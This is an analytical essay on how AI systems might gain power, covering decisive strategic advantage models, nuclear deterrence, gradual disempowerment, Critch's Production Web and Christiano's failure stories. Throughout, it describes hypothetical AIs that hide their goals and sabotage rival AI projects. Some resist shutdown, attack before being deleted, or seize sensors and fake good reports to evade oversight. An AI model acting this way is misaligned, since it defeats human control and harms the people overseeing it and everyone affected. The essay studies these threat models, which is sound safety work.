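The bootstrapping objection works only if the AI starts with few resources and being exposed would endanger it. The first condition mostly fails inside a large AI company. The AI begins with computing power, skilled labour and access that a newcomer might need years to acquire, and making another copy of itself takes almost no resources. It still lacks factories, energy and armed force, and to overcome that it needs either a discovery that replaces them or a long wait while people build them.

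The claim about exposure still holds, because the company owns the machines, can record what its agents do, and can end a test without asking anyone's permission. But to stop the AI, its staff have to notice that something is wrong, understand it and act on it. If they managed each of these half the time, only one incident in eight would end the AI's bid for power, and the AI would have about a 26% chance of getting through ten incidents. If they managed each 90% of the time, 73% of incidents would end the bid, and the AI's chance of getting through ten would be about two in a million.

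OpenAI's staff first noticed something in late May but did not understand it until 19 or 20 July. A fast takeoff would leave people less time to work out what they were seeing. A race would also give them a reason not to act once they knew. In *AI 2027*, this is why the committee votes to continue.

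## One project pulling ahead over several years

A slow takeoff gives an AI years to gather spare resources, but everyone else has those years too. Many people who expect a slow takeoff conclude that nobody will win outright, because rivals will stay close behind the leader and can unite against it. Others think a modest lead could compound until one company or country could overpower the rest. If so, an AI inside the leading project, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, could gain spare resources just by staying in that project.

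### Thirty years ahead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a project's lead could compound. He accepted for the sake of argument that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a forecast he had heard from Christiano. Even then, he gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

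He began with history, using chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning about nine games in ten. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have rated 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. His boldest example was Germany in 1939, which he thought could have beaten the whole world of 1910. In reality no country got 30 years ahead of the rest, because several advanced countries always kept one another in check.

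If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would equal 30 years of progress at the current rate. Technology companies are often that far ahead of their competitors.

Kokotajlo argued that one project could keep its lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, every project can use discoveries that anyone has made public, but only the leader can use the ones it hoards, so it needs only the largest private stock to stay ahead. He expected the leader to keep its secrets fairly well, because leaks and spying depend on people, who would not become 10 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. The leader also would not have to sell its discoveries early to raise money, since DeepMind's parent company was already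 covering losses of about a billion dollars a year.

He imagined a one-year lead that narrowed to six months partway through the takeoff, and equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress in the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of that era, six months equal only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he needed.

### The flaw he found

Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of this argument in January 2021, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. When everyone innovates 10 times faster, a project needs 10 times as many secret discoveries to stay three years ahead.

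He compared two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind. This holds if each project makes all its own discoveries. Public discoveries are like a strong wind pushing both cars, and if most discoveries are public, the gap in seconds shrinks.

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the leader has 30 discoveries that its closest rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 a year, so the lead is three years. Progress then becomes about 10 times faster. Both projects now get 90 discoveries a year from public sources, while the leader makes 10 of its own and the rival makes 8. Three years later the leader is 36 discoveries ahead, but the rival gains 98 a year, so the lead is only about four months.

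Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive in a soft takeoff and that leads of this length were common, but he gave up the claim that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for long enough. In the comments he said that the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because a lead shrinks automatically when many projects share in the progress. But he thought it would probably be enough if about 30% of the important research happened inside one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

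In 2025 Kokotajlo returned to the subject in a comment on the LessWrong version of Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He argued that if one country's AI made progress 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would equal about 50 years of normal progress. Foreign engineers would still take the usual months or years to copy the country's products, which would be obsolete by then.

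Davidson asked why copying would not speed up too, since the other countries would also have AI. Kokotajlo was assuming that the leader's rivals had no comparable AI, and Davidson agreed that Germany might then be unable to catch up in time. But Davidson expected the burst of software progress to end eventually and other countries to get AI about as good as the leader's. If building factories and robots took many more years, they could use that time to catch up.

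This version avoids the 2019 mistake if the leader makes most of its discoveries itself, because its lead then stays at six months while progress accelerates. In a slow takeoff with many projects and a lot of published research, the leader relies heavily on discoveries made by others, so the mistake remains.

### Tanks without fuel

A commenter on the 2019 post objected to the Germany example for a different reason, arguing that the Germany of 1939 relied on foreign trade and modern transport. The world of 1910 lacked some of the goods it needed and had too little of others, so its tanks would win every battle they reached but then run out of fuel.

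Kokotajlo replied that Germany could conquer western Europe before its economy collapsed, and then use the industry there. The commenter doubted that Germany had enough fuel and munitions in reserve to finish the conquest, or that the factories and refineries of 1910 could make fuel and steel of the quality and in the quantities its army needed. Kokotajlo conceded that the commenter might be right.

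This is the bootstrapping objection applied to a country. Germany would have a huge technological lead but would still lack the spare resources to survive until it had captured or built a new supply chain. An AI that had designed better chips would be in a similar position if nobody would make them.

But a company that pulls ahead over several years can keep buying what it needs, whereas time travel cuts off every supplier overnight. The company can buy openly, which removes most of the danger of exposure, and stockpile supplies before it quarrels with anyone. The sellers might still refuse, or demand a large share of the profits.

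Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. If a leading AI company offered ASML a bad deal, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo suggested that the AI company could buy ASML, bribe its staff to leave or pay its suppliers to switch customers. Davidson thought going to the suppliers would still take many months, since ASML had built its factories from years of the suppliers' output. He conceded that ASML would lose its bargaining power if the leader could sabotage other AI projects for years.

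In his essay, Davidson also estimates how quickly a single company would have to grow. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. A company that had acquired $1 trillion of it would need nearly nine doublings to overtake everyone else. If it had nine months before a rival matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson expected each doubling to take about a year soon after human-level AI arrived. At that rate, overtaking the world would take almost nine years. He later thought a company might grow faster, because its AI would have improved a great deal by then, but he still thought it unlikely.

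A country has better odds because it starts with more resources. Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output if it leads in AI, and could then outgrow all other countries combined, even if they traded with one another. But it would have to stop its technology from spreading, which means blocking sales that its own companies want to make. Most of the world's factories are abroad, so American AI would probably earn the most by helping foreign workers build robots there. A country that sold its AI freely would therefore also help its rivals grow.

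### When does a lead last?

A company or country growing faster than its rivals can afford more backups every year. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines whether it keeps growing faster. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that leaves the follower with no policy that could restore the balance in time. He distinguishes this from the power to coerce anyone.

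His model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware available to run it. The leader has a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades. If neither bloc is short of hardware, two equations govern what happens next:

change in quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × usage gap

change in usage gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × usage gap

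A negative λ means that a gap tends to close by itself, for instance because the follower copies the leader's technology. β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and ρ measures how much improving the AI increases its use. Sytsma calls this loop between use and improvement a development flywheel. If both λs are negative, the lead fades when λₓλ_z is larger than βρ and grows when βρ is larger. With both λs at −0.2, for example, λₓλ_z is 0.04. The lead fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, because βρ is then 0.01, and grows if they are both 0.3, because βρ is then 0.09.

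A shortage of chips stops the flywheel, because the leader cannot use more AI than its hardware can run. But scarce hardware can also protect the lead, because a richer bloc can buy more hardware, use more AI, learn from it and become richer still. In the simplest version of this case, the lead can grow if βμ is larger than λₓ(λₕ + μ), where μ is how strongly extra income raises investment in hardware and λₕ is the hardware gap's own tendency to close or widen.

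If λₓ is positive, better AI directly speeds up the leader's research, as in an intelligence explosion, and the lead grows whatever the other values are.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The two blocs converged in about 21% of them, while in about 51% the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made the extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

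These percentages depend heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. He drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λₓ. The other 82 came from the roughly 1,500 runs in which λₓ was not positive, a rate of about 5%. In this model, then, a lead seldom becomes overwhelming without an intelligence explosion.

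Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. It could restrict the leader's supply of chips and slow its research ("denial"), or keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets ("containment").

| Follower's response | Hundredfold gaps prevented, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gaps prevented, without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
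| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier usually helped more than acting harder. So without an intelligence explosion, a slow takeoff leaves a long period in which the leader has plenty of slack but others can still stop it. The model assumes that the others recognize the danger and can organize a response. It also assumes AI does what its owners want, so it cannot show whether an AI would take control of the leading bloc.

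### Winning with less than total superiority

A project may not need to be 100 times richer than everyone else. In 2016, Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI could win with a fairly small edge in one ability, if its attack in that area was stronger than humanity's defence. His example was an AI that was better at biological warfare than people were at resisting it, and moderately good at logistics and production. It would release plagues, then rebuild with drone factories it had bought legally.

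Sotala drew on the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that defenders have to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. That favours an AI that aims to do damage. Sotala stresses that an AI that wants to rule still has to keep the electricity on afterwards. The AI in his scenario can do so because it owns factories before it attacks, and a slow takeoff makes factories much easier to buy.

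*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to cause a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least ten million people. An AI could have this much power without being able to take over. It might also act before it was ready because it feared that another AI would act first. If it had a 20% chance of winning now and a 60% chance in two years provided no rival had won by then, it would do better to act now if it thought a rival was more than two-thirds likely to win in the meantime. Competition can therefore leave a leading AI less time to build up slack.

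In another of Sotala's scenarios, which involves no attack, Google follows the advice of an AI strategist that officially controls nothing. The advice makes the company more powerful, then leads it into increasingly questionable actions, until society can no longer stop it. The AI also writes code that quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects. The company provides both the AI's slack and a respectable explanation for acquiring it.

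### A first strike that nobody can rehearse

Even enormous wealth does not guarantee control over a country with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this point in an exchange with Davidson, who posted it below his essay. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country. The gap with North Korea is already ten times as large as the hundredfold gap in Sytsma's model.

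Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, that a country can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to hit back. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all the weapons at once, cut the communications needed to launch them, or shoot down almost every missile. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be a disaster.

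The weaker side now has the slack-rich strategy, like the commander who sent three convoys and needed only one to arrive. If it has ten hidden submarines and missile launchers, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, the attacker has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To raise that to 95%, the attacker would need about a 99.5% chance against each target. If the defender spread its weapons over 100 targets, the attacker would need 99.95%.

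This kind of slack can be cheap. According to 80,000 Hours' transcript, a defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy launchers or play recordings of submarines underwater. By contrast, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on missile defences that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the crew to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

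A rich attacker can have backups too, such as aiming several warheads at each target and attacking the communications in several ways. But it cannot test the plan on the real target, because a realistic test would look like the start of a war. It can practise on models of the enemy's networks, but these are only as good as its knowledge of secret systems. If it has misunderstood how those systems work, all the backups that rely on the same mistake may fail together.

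The calculation changes if the defender's weapons share a weakness. For example, a new way to see through seawater could expose every submarine at once. When Rodriguez asked how much of the case for deterrence would remain in a very fast takeoff, Winter-Levy said it depended mainly on how fast AI progressed compared with how fast other countries adapted. Rivals would see a country filling the oceans with sensors, but they might get no warning if it suddenly got better at analyzing existing satellite images. Even then, he expected armed forces to need time to test the new methods and change their plans, and a president might not believe an AI that claimed to have found every Chinese weapon.

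Davidson answered that a country with such a large economic lead would also have a large technological lead, and would probably eventually find a way to disable its rivals' weapons. That may be right over decades, but it does not help a leader that has to act within a year or two, before it can be confident that its method works.

Nuclear weapons would deter an AI only if it had something to lose. An AI that needed data centres and power stations would have good reason to avoid a nuclear war, but much less reason if it expected its makers to delete it next week. This fits Sotala's warning that an AI under threat might attack before it had the means to rebuild.

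Deterrence also protects countries mainly against attack from outside. In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo imagined a corporation taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, rather than fighting it. The corporation's own AI would probably have taken over the corporation first. An AI that succeeded in this would not need to find the country's submarines, because their officers would still be following orders from their own government, which the AI would control.

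## Power gained through ordinary economic use

Even the AI in Kokotajlo's lobbying example has to hide what it wants. Some of the best-known stories about AI taking power depend much less on secrecy, because nobody in them sets out to seize it. Companies, governments and ordinary people give AI systems more money, machines and authority because the systems do good work, until people decide little themselves. People who raise the bootstrapping objection ask where an AI would get its first resources, and in these stories they come from its customers.

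### How a company hands over its decisions

Suppose a supermarket chain lets an AI decide how much bread to order. Less bread goes to waste, so the chain also lets the AI choose suppliers and set prices. Rival chains copy this because they are losing customers. The chains are the bakeries' biggest customers and now want an answer to every offer within seconds, at any hour, so the bakeries automate their sales offices. Ten years later, the first chain's last experienced buyer retires, and nobody is left who could do the job without the AI.

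*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the pressures behind this kind of change. Companies that insist on close human oversight react more slowly than those that don't. Training a person takes years, while a company can copy an AI for the cost of the computing power. Employers must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security contributions, few of which have an equivalent for software. People also stop learning a skill, and firms stop teaching it, once they expect AI to take it over, so human ability may start to shrink before AI can replace it.

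AI can come to run much of an industry through competition, even if no company run by people ever switches to AI. Suppose that companies run by AI own 10% of an industry's assets and grow by 20% a year, while companies run by people own the other 90% and grow by 3%. The AI-run share reaches about 34% after 10 years and 70% after 20.

Supervision also gets harder. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the management idea of span of control to AI, where it means the number of agents an expert can watch without getting too tired or missing too many errors. A supermarket supervisor who can check 200 decisions a day covers 20% of them when the AI makes 1,000, but only 0.2% when it makes 100,000. The chain can hire more supervisors, an expense its rivals may not take on, or have a second AI check the first.

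### Christiano's first story

Paul Christiano described an early version of this process in 2019, as an alternative to the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. He distinguished goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different arguments and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would be good for the country is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was useful. Machine learning works by trial and error, so Christiano expected it to become much better at persuading Bob than at advising him well.

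In the story, police forces, companies and governments set AI systems to work on things they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes. One commenter imagined a system that cut reported crime by making the report forms longer. People notice tricks like this and correct them, which works for a while. But as the systems grow more complicated, people need AI to find the corrections too, and they can train that AI only on things they can measure. Because people keep getting richer, experts honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. Countries that slow down fall behind. Human intentions gradually come to have little effect on where society is going, with no clear point at which this happens.

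The institutions that use the AI provide all its resources, and no AI in this story plans a takeover. (Christiano's essay has a second story, in which AI systems do seek influence and there is an open break.)

The commenter who discussed report forms doubted that the result would be much worse than modern capitalism. They argued that a system learning by trial and error would get caught several times before it found a trick that people missed, and that each scandal would make people slower to trust the next system. This argument works well for forms but less well for harms that take decades to show up, as the slow response to climate change suggests.

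Another commenter thought the situation Christiano described could not last. If people still had AI systems that mostly did what they wanted, they would use them to fix it, and if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose everything else. Christiano later said he expected the problem to become permanent mainly through AI seeking power. So his scenario may need an AI that wants power at some point, even if it can begin without one.

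In a 2021 interview on AXRP, he explained why people might be unable to go back. By then they would depend on a collective system much more powerful than they were, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, most of them not human, would oppose undoing the change. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, he said the most likely danger was a world in which very few people understood the most important fields.

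### Critch's Production Web, slow and fast

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made the economics more concrete in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His main story, the Production Web, begins with software that helps managers by analysing a company's cash flow and internal messages. The software proves able to do nearly all of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

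The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because they close deals faster than other companies. They include mines, builders, utilities and factories whose robots can make almost anything, so together they can operate without outside supplies. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow, and this leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Nobody can win a lawsuit against them, since American competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting wonderful products at very low prices.

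By the time people agree that something has gone badly wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' sites are too well defended to shut down. The companies keep producing and gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until everybody dies.

Investors and customers provide the resources here, and no AI needs a plan to overthrow anyone. Critch blames competitive pressure, which he compares to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep walking and the friend catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still gets there. He also tells versions of the story in which engineers lose their jobs before managers or banks automate to keep up, and both end the same way. In the bank version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some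 countries relax the rules to attract business, their economies boom, and the stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

Critch also wrote a fast version, the Flash Economy, in which everything happens in under two years.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Day 1 | A company releases free software for building automated organisations that arrange deals by email and take a cut of the profits |
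| Day 60 | Dozens of these organisations are running |
| Day 90 | Many can predict human institutions, including the stock market, extremely well |
| Day 150 | They have deals with almost every major company |
| Months 6–12 | One of them buys large property companies and starts giving away houses, while others have mines and factories built |
| Year 2 | They get rid of all nuclear weapons, sending armed drones to persuade some leaders, and cover the Earth with factories that build more factories |

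The automated organisations begin with almost nothing, like the lone AI in a takeover from scratch, but they don't have to hide their existence as it does. They do hide some of their methods. Some, for example, secretly run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies in ways that make those companies more willing to deal with the organisations. Governments and well-connected executives notice how fast the organisations are growing, but this does them little harm in the first year. Most people are delighted with them, partly because of the flattering news they read, and many homeowners who might object receive free cars and yachts. The failure of one organisation matters little because there are dozens of others. The drones appear only in the second year, when the organisations already have an industrial base.

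AI can therefore grow extremely fast and still gain most of its power by making deals and producing things that people want. The timetable is the weak point, since five months is very little time for almost every major company to sign contracts with a new kind of partner. Kruel's objection that factories take years to build also applies fully to the second half of the first year. The factories of year two are even more extreme, because each takes six hours to assemble and produces five more every day. One factory could become a million in about eight days if materials never ran short. This growth resembles that of the self-replicating machines in the basement story, except that customers have paid for the first factory.

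### When nobody needs the workers

A reader of Critch's post asked where a company with well-behaved AI would go wrong. The reader suggested that it could automate everything, trade with other companies and be just as efficient as they are, then spend its profits on whatever its shareholders wanted. If every company did this, the machines would still be working for people.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a reason why this might not be enough. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot function without them. Consumers can buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. According to the paper, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy, and around 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work, workers receive less of the money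 and have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what workers want.

Governments also need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, so they have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens even less. People could still vote while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

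Some obvious remedies would move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, people would depend on the state, but it would no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting the assets that AI systems may own, but they regard such limits as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that impose it alone will fall behind.

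Owning shares may not protect people for long either. The paper cites Beren Millidge's argument about the English landed aristocracy, which was very powerful at the start of the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats stayed rich for generations, but this is only partly reassuring to a sceptic of AI takeover. It fits the paper's milder outcome, where people remain prosperous but decide less and less. In the harsher outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

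In this account, firms, governments and individuals supply the resources, and every AI may be doing what its user asked. This is the main difference from the earlier stories about Agent-4 and escaped systems. Training AI to be obedient would prevent what happens in those stories, but it would not stop obedient AI from making most people unnecessary.

### Less ability, more cooperation

In 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven takeover scenarios, including Christiano's and Critch's. They found that an AI generally needs less takeover ability in slow scenarios than in fast ones, because people give it power that it would otherwise have to take. But slow scenarios need a reason why people would keep deploying dangerous systems for years.

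| Story | Ability the AI needs to take over | What has to be true of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain in a box | Enough to defeat everyone from a standing start | Someone builds it; after that, people have no time to react |
| One leading project | Very high, because it has to beat rival AIs, though it starts with a lot | One group gets far ahead |
| Flash Economy | Not enough to win at first; it strikes after building its own infrastructure | Benefits arrive so quickly that governments don't interfere |
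| Production Web | Lower, since AI already runs much of the economy | Very strong competition keeps people going despite clear warnings |
| Christiano's first story | Effectively none | Fairly strong competition, with few visible disasters |

A scenario that requires almost nothing of the AI requires a great deal of the public, which must keep cooperating for years. The Production Web requires more public cooperation than Christiano's story does, because its warnings are harder to miss. Someone optimistic about human institutions can therefore reject the slow scenarios without making any claim about friction or spare resources.

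Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological case for such optimism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He complains that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* include feedback only when it makes matters worse. In these accounts, each loss of human influence leads to another, and people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. History contains more strikes, movements and reversals than such accounts allow. Jedlička also points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a healthy bank. The fear of advanced AI might therefore cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

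In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. These statements are better evidence that people will notice AI gaining power than that they will succeed in reversing it. The evidence for a successful reversal is weak because a supermarket chain still gains just as much from automating its purchasing.

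The earlier model of growth and discovery can also show the effect of a backlash. Instead of a chance that people find and end a secret bid, there is a yearly chance that voters or governments reverse an open handover for good. At 5% a year, a 20-year handover has a 36% chance of being completed, and a two-year handover has a 90% chance. Kulveit and his co-authors would object that a reversal gets harder as people lose influence. If the yearly chance starts at 5% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the 20-year handover's chance of being completed rises to about 64%.

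### How far the handover had gone by late 2026

People have begun to let AI agents spend their money. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts that a user connects. Fortune reported that OpenAI opened them on 2 December to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A Dot starts with access to its user's email account and perhaps a credit card, which the agents in AISI's tests would have had to obtain by deception. The user can also quickly revoke that access.

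AI had also become much better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A client could therefore give a large share of such projects to an AI, but the index does not measure how much work clients actually give it.

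In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect this gap between ability and use to last. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless somebody redesigned them.

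They also see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. But scores on the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects that people judge and no simple program could mark, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. This suggests that AI is also getting better at work that is hard to check, at least when a client has specified the result. Running a company involves more open-ended decisions than these projects do.

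*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that where safety is critical, people adopt AI decades after its invention. If that pattern holds, AI will run advertising and purchasing long before it runs power stations or weapons. So the assets it would most need for an open takeover would be among the last that people gave it.

But slow adoption by existing organisations does less to slow AI's spread if new ones can replace them. In the example of the two groups of companies, the older group never adopted AI and still lost most of the industry. Hospitals and power companies are better protected from such competition than supermarkets because they need licences. The slow-adoption argument therefore depends partly on regulation, and in Critch's story governments relax regulation because they want their economies to grow.

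### Using an asset and controlling it

An AI that manages a warehouse decides where goods are stored, but it controls the warehouse only if it can keep making those decisions after the owner tells it to stop. Until then, the warehouse is an entrusted resource, meaning one that an AI operates for people who can, at least formally, take it back.

Companies have long separated ownership from management. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) explains that the law encourages owners to delegate to managers because managers can respond to events that no rulebook covers. In return, managers owe owners loyalty and care. As automation improves, a company can move routine operations into separate legal entities that follow detailed written instructions, which makes those duties matter less. The owner's protection then depends on how good the instructions are and whether anyone still understands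 the business well enough to revise them.

Formal control can mean little in practice. A retail chain may have the legal right to dismiss its purchasing AI tomorrow, but it can hardly use that right if its shelves would be empty within a week. This is still different from losing the right altogether. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way ever to regain it. Depending on AI or temporarily handing over control does not meet that standard. The chain, for example, could still pay to train new buyers.

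Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines when AI's gain in power would mean a loss for people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes three ways he thinks this could happen. AI could exercise power over people, undermine their ability to get what they want, or come to play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Only the first clearly resembles a conquest. Christiano's first story is mostly about the third, which could happen while people were comfortable and nobody was giving them orders.

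The bootstrapping objection does not apply to gradual disempowerment. Its fourth premise is about what an AI has when it begins its bid for power, and in this scenario no AI makes a bid. Someone could therefore accept every step of the objection and still expect gradual disempowerment. Friction would certainly set back particular companies, but not the process as a whole. The economy has enough slack to absorb their failures, although nobody planned it for this purpose. If each of 100 firms has a one-in-ten chance of automating successfully this year, and their chances are independent, about ten will succeed and the others can copy them.

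If an AI in such an economy does want power, the objection applies again, but its fourth premise is much weaker. The AI may already run warehouses, bank accounts and fleets of trucks, having gained control of them without doing anything suspicious. These resources count as slack in its bid for power only to the extent that it can use them for its own ends. An AI that manages a billion-dollar fund can easily absorb a bad trade, but it has no fallback if the owner closes the account.

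## From resources held in trust to control

An AI that runs a port can use its cranes, trucks and payroll, but the port authority can replace it next week. To take control of such resources, an AI would have to stop the owners from taking them back, get other AI systems to help or not interfere, and overcome any defences that people had built while handing over the work. It could fail at any of these, so part of the bootstrapping objection may hold even in an economy that AI already runs.

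The AIs in Christiano's first story of gradual decline don't face these problems, because they never openly break with humans. He has written two other stories in which AIs do openly break with humans.

### Two slow stories that end suddenly

The second half of Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how training might accidentally produce AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep whichever version of a system scores best, and a system that wants influence has good reason to score well, because good work earns it more responsibility. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. He saw reason to worry because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. But training changes a system in small steps, so it might come to do roughly what people want before it is clever enough to pretend to.

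At first these systems make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company absconds with money or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources to stop people from shutting it down. People deal with each case. Eventually the economy depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems have more incentive to secure their position after a collapse than to stay in favour before it.

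Christiano expects people to lose control of AI systems during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would malfunction in the unfamiliar conditions. This would make conditions stranger for other systems, which would malfunction too, and frightened people would add to the chaos. Afterwards, people would face powerful systems that they could not get rid of.

Kruel thought mishaps would ruin the AI's plans, but in this scenario a mishap starts the takeover, and no AI has to have caused it. The scenario's weakness is that the AI systems rely on the same power lines and repair crews as everyone else, so a collapse might shut them down too. They would need their own backups, such as separate power supplies and robots that can do repairs. An economy run by AI might well have both.

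Christiano's other story, from 2021, is about systems that pursue good reports. People can no longer follow what automated factories, investment funds and armies are doing, so they judge them by results. When a fund turns out to be a Ponzi scheme, or a factory colludes with its auditors, people penalize the systems responsible and add more cameras, satellites and audits. The systems learn to avoid anything that could ever lead to a bad report. For years the best way to do this is to avoid causing trouble, but eventually it is to seize the sensors. Machines plant flaws in the sensors, disrupt communications, take over the data centres, permanently fill the training records with good reports, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

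He did not offer this story as his main forecast. Compared with what he expected, it assumes that AI is harder to make trustworthy and that society copes better, and it still ends worse.

### Taking the port back

A port authority that loses faith in its AI can replace it with another, just as owners dismiss bad managers. This works if the fault was limited to the first AI. If both AIs came from the same developer or learned from similar data, the second may have the same fault.

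Going back to human managers is more reliable but costs more. Suppose it would cost the port authority $50 million in delays and training, while leaving a disloyal AI in charge would cost it $1 billion. The authority should then remove the AI if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the AI is disloyal. Ten years later, the experienced planners have retired and the cost of going back has risen to $500 million, so the authority needs to be more than 50% sure, even though the AI is no more trustworthy than before. The authority also counts only its own losses, and most of the harm from a takeover would fall on other people, so it will wait longer than they would want it to.

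Countries have a similar problem. In the sensor story, people could still shut down the new factories while experts investigated, but a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant. Its own AI systems can produce convincing forecasts of what would happen if China continued. Gibbs reports that Christiano, in his November 2026 lectures, described a version he considers one of the most likely routes to disaster, in which the United States concludes that further development is unsafe, but only after an adversary has obtained the technology.

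An owner also has to learn that something is wrong, and in the sensor story the systems keep that report from arriving. Even an owner who knows may be unable to take back a port, despite having a legal right to it, if the only police and soldiers who could enforce that right are on the AI systems' side. *What failure looks like* includes a bloodless ending in which military leaders issue an order and find it ignored. They try to respond, but the response depends on the same automated institutions. A commenter on the essay thought readers were missing how much force this implied, since any effective army would by then consist of robots.

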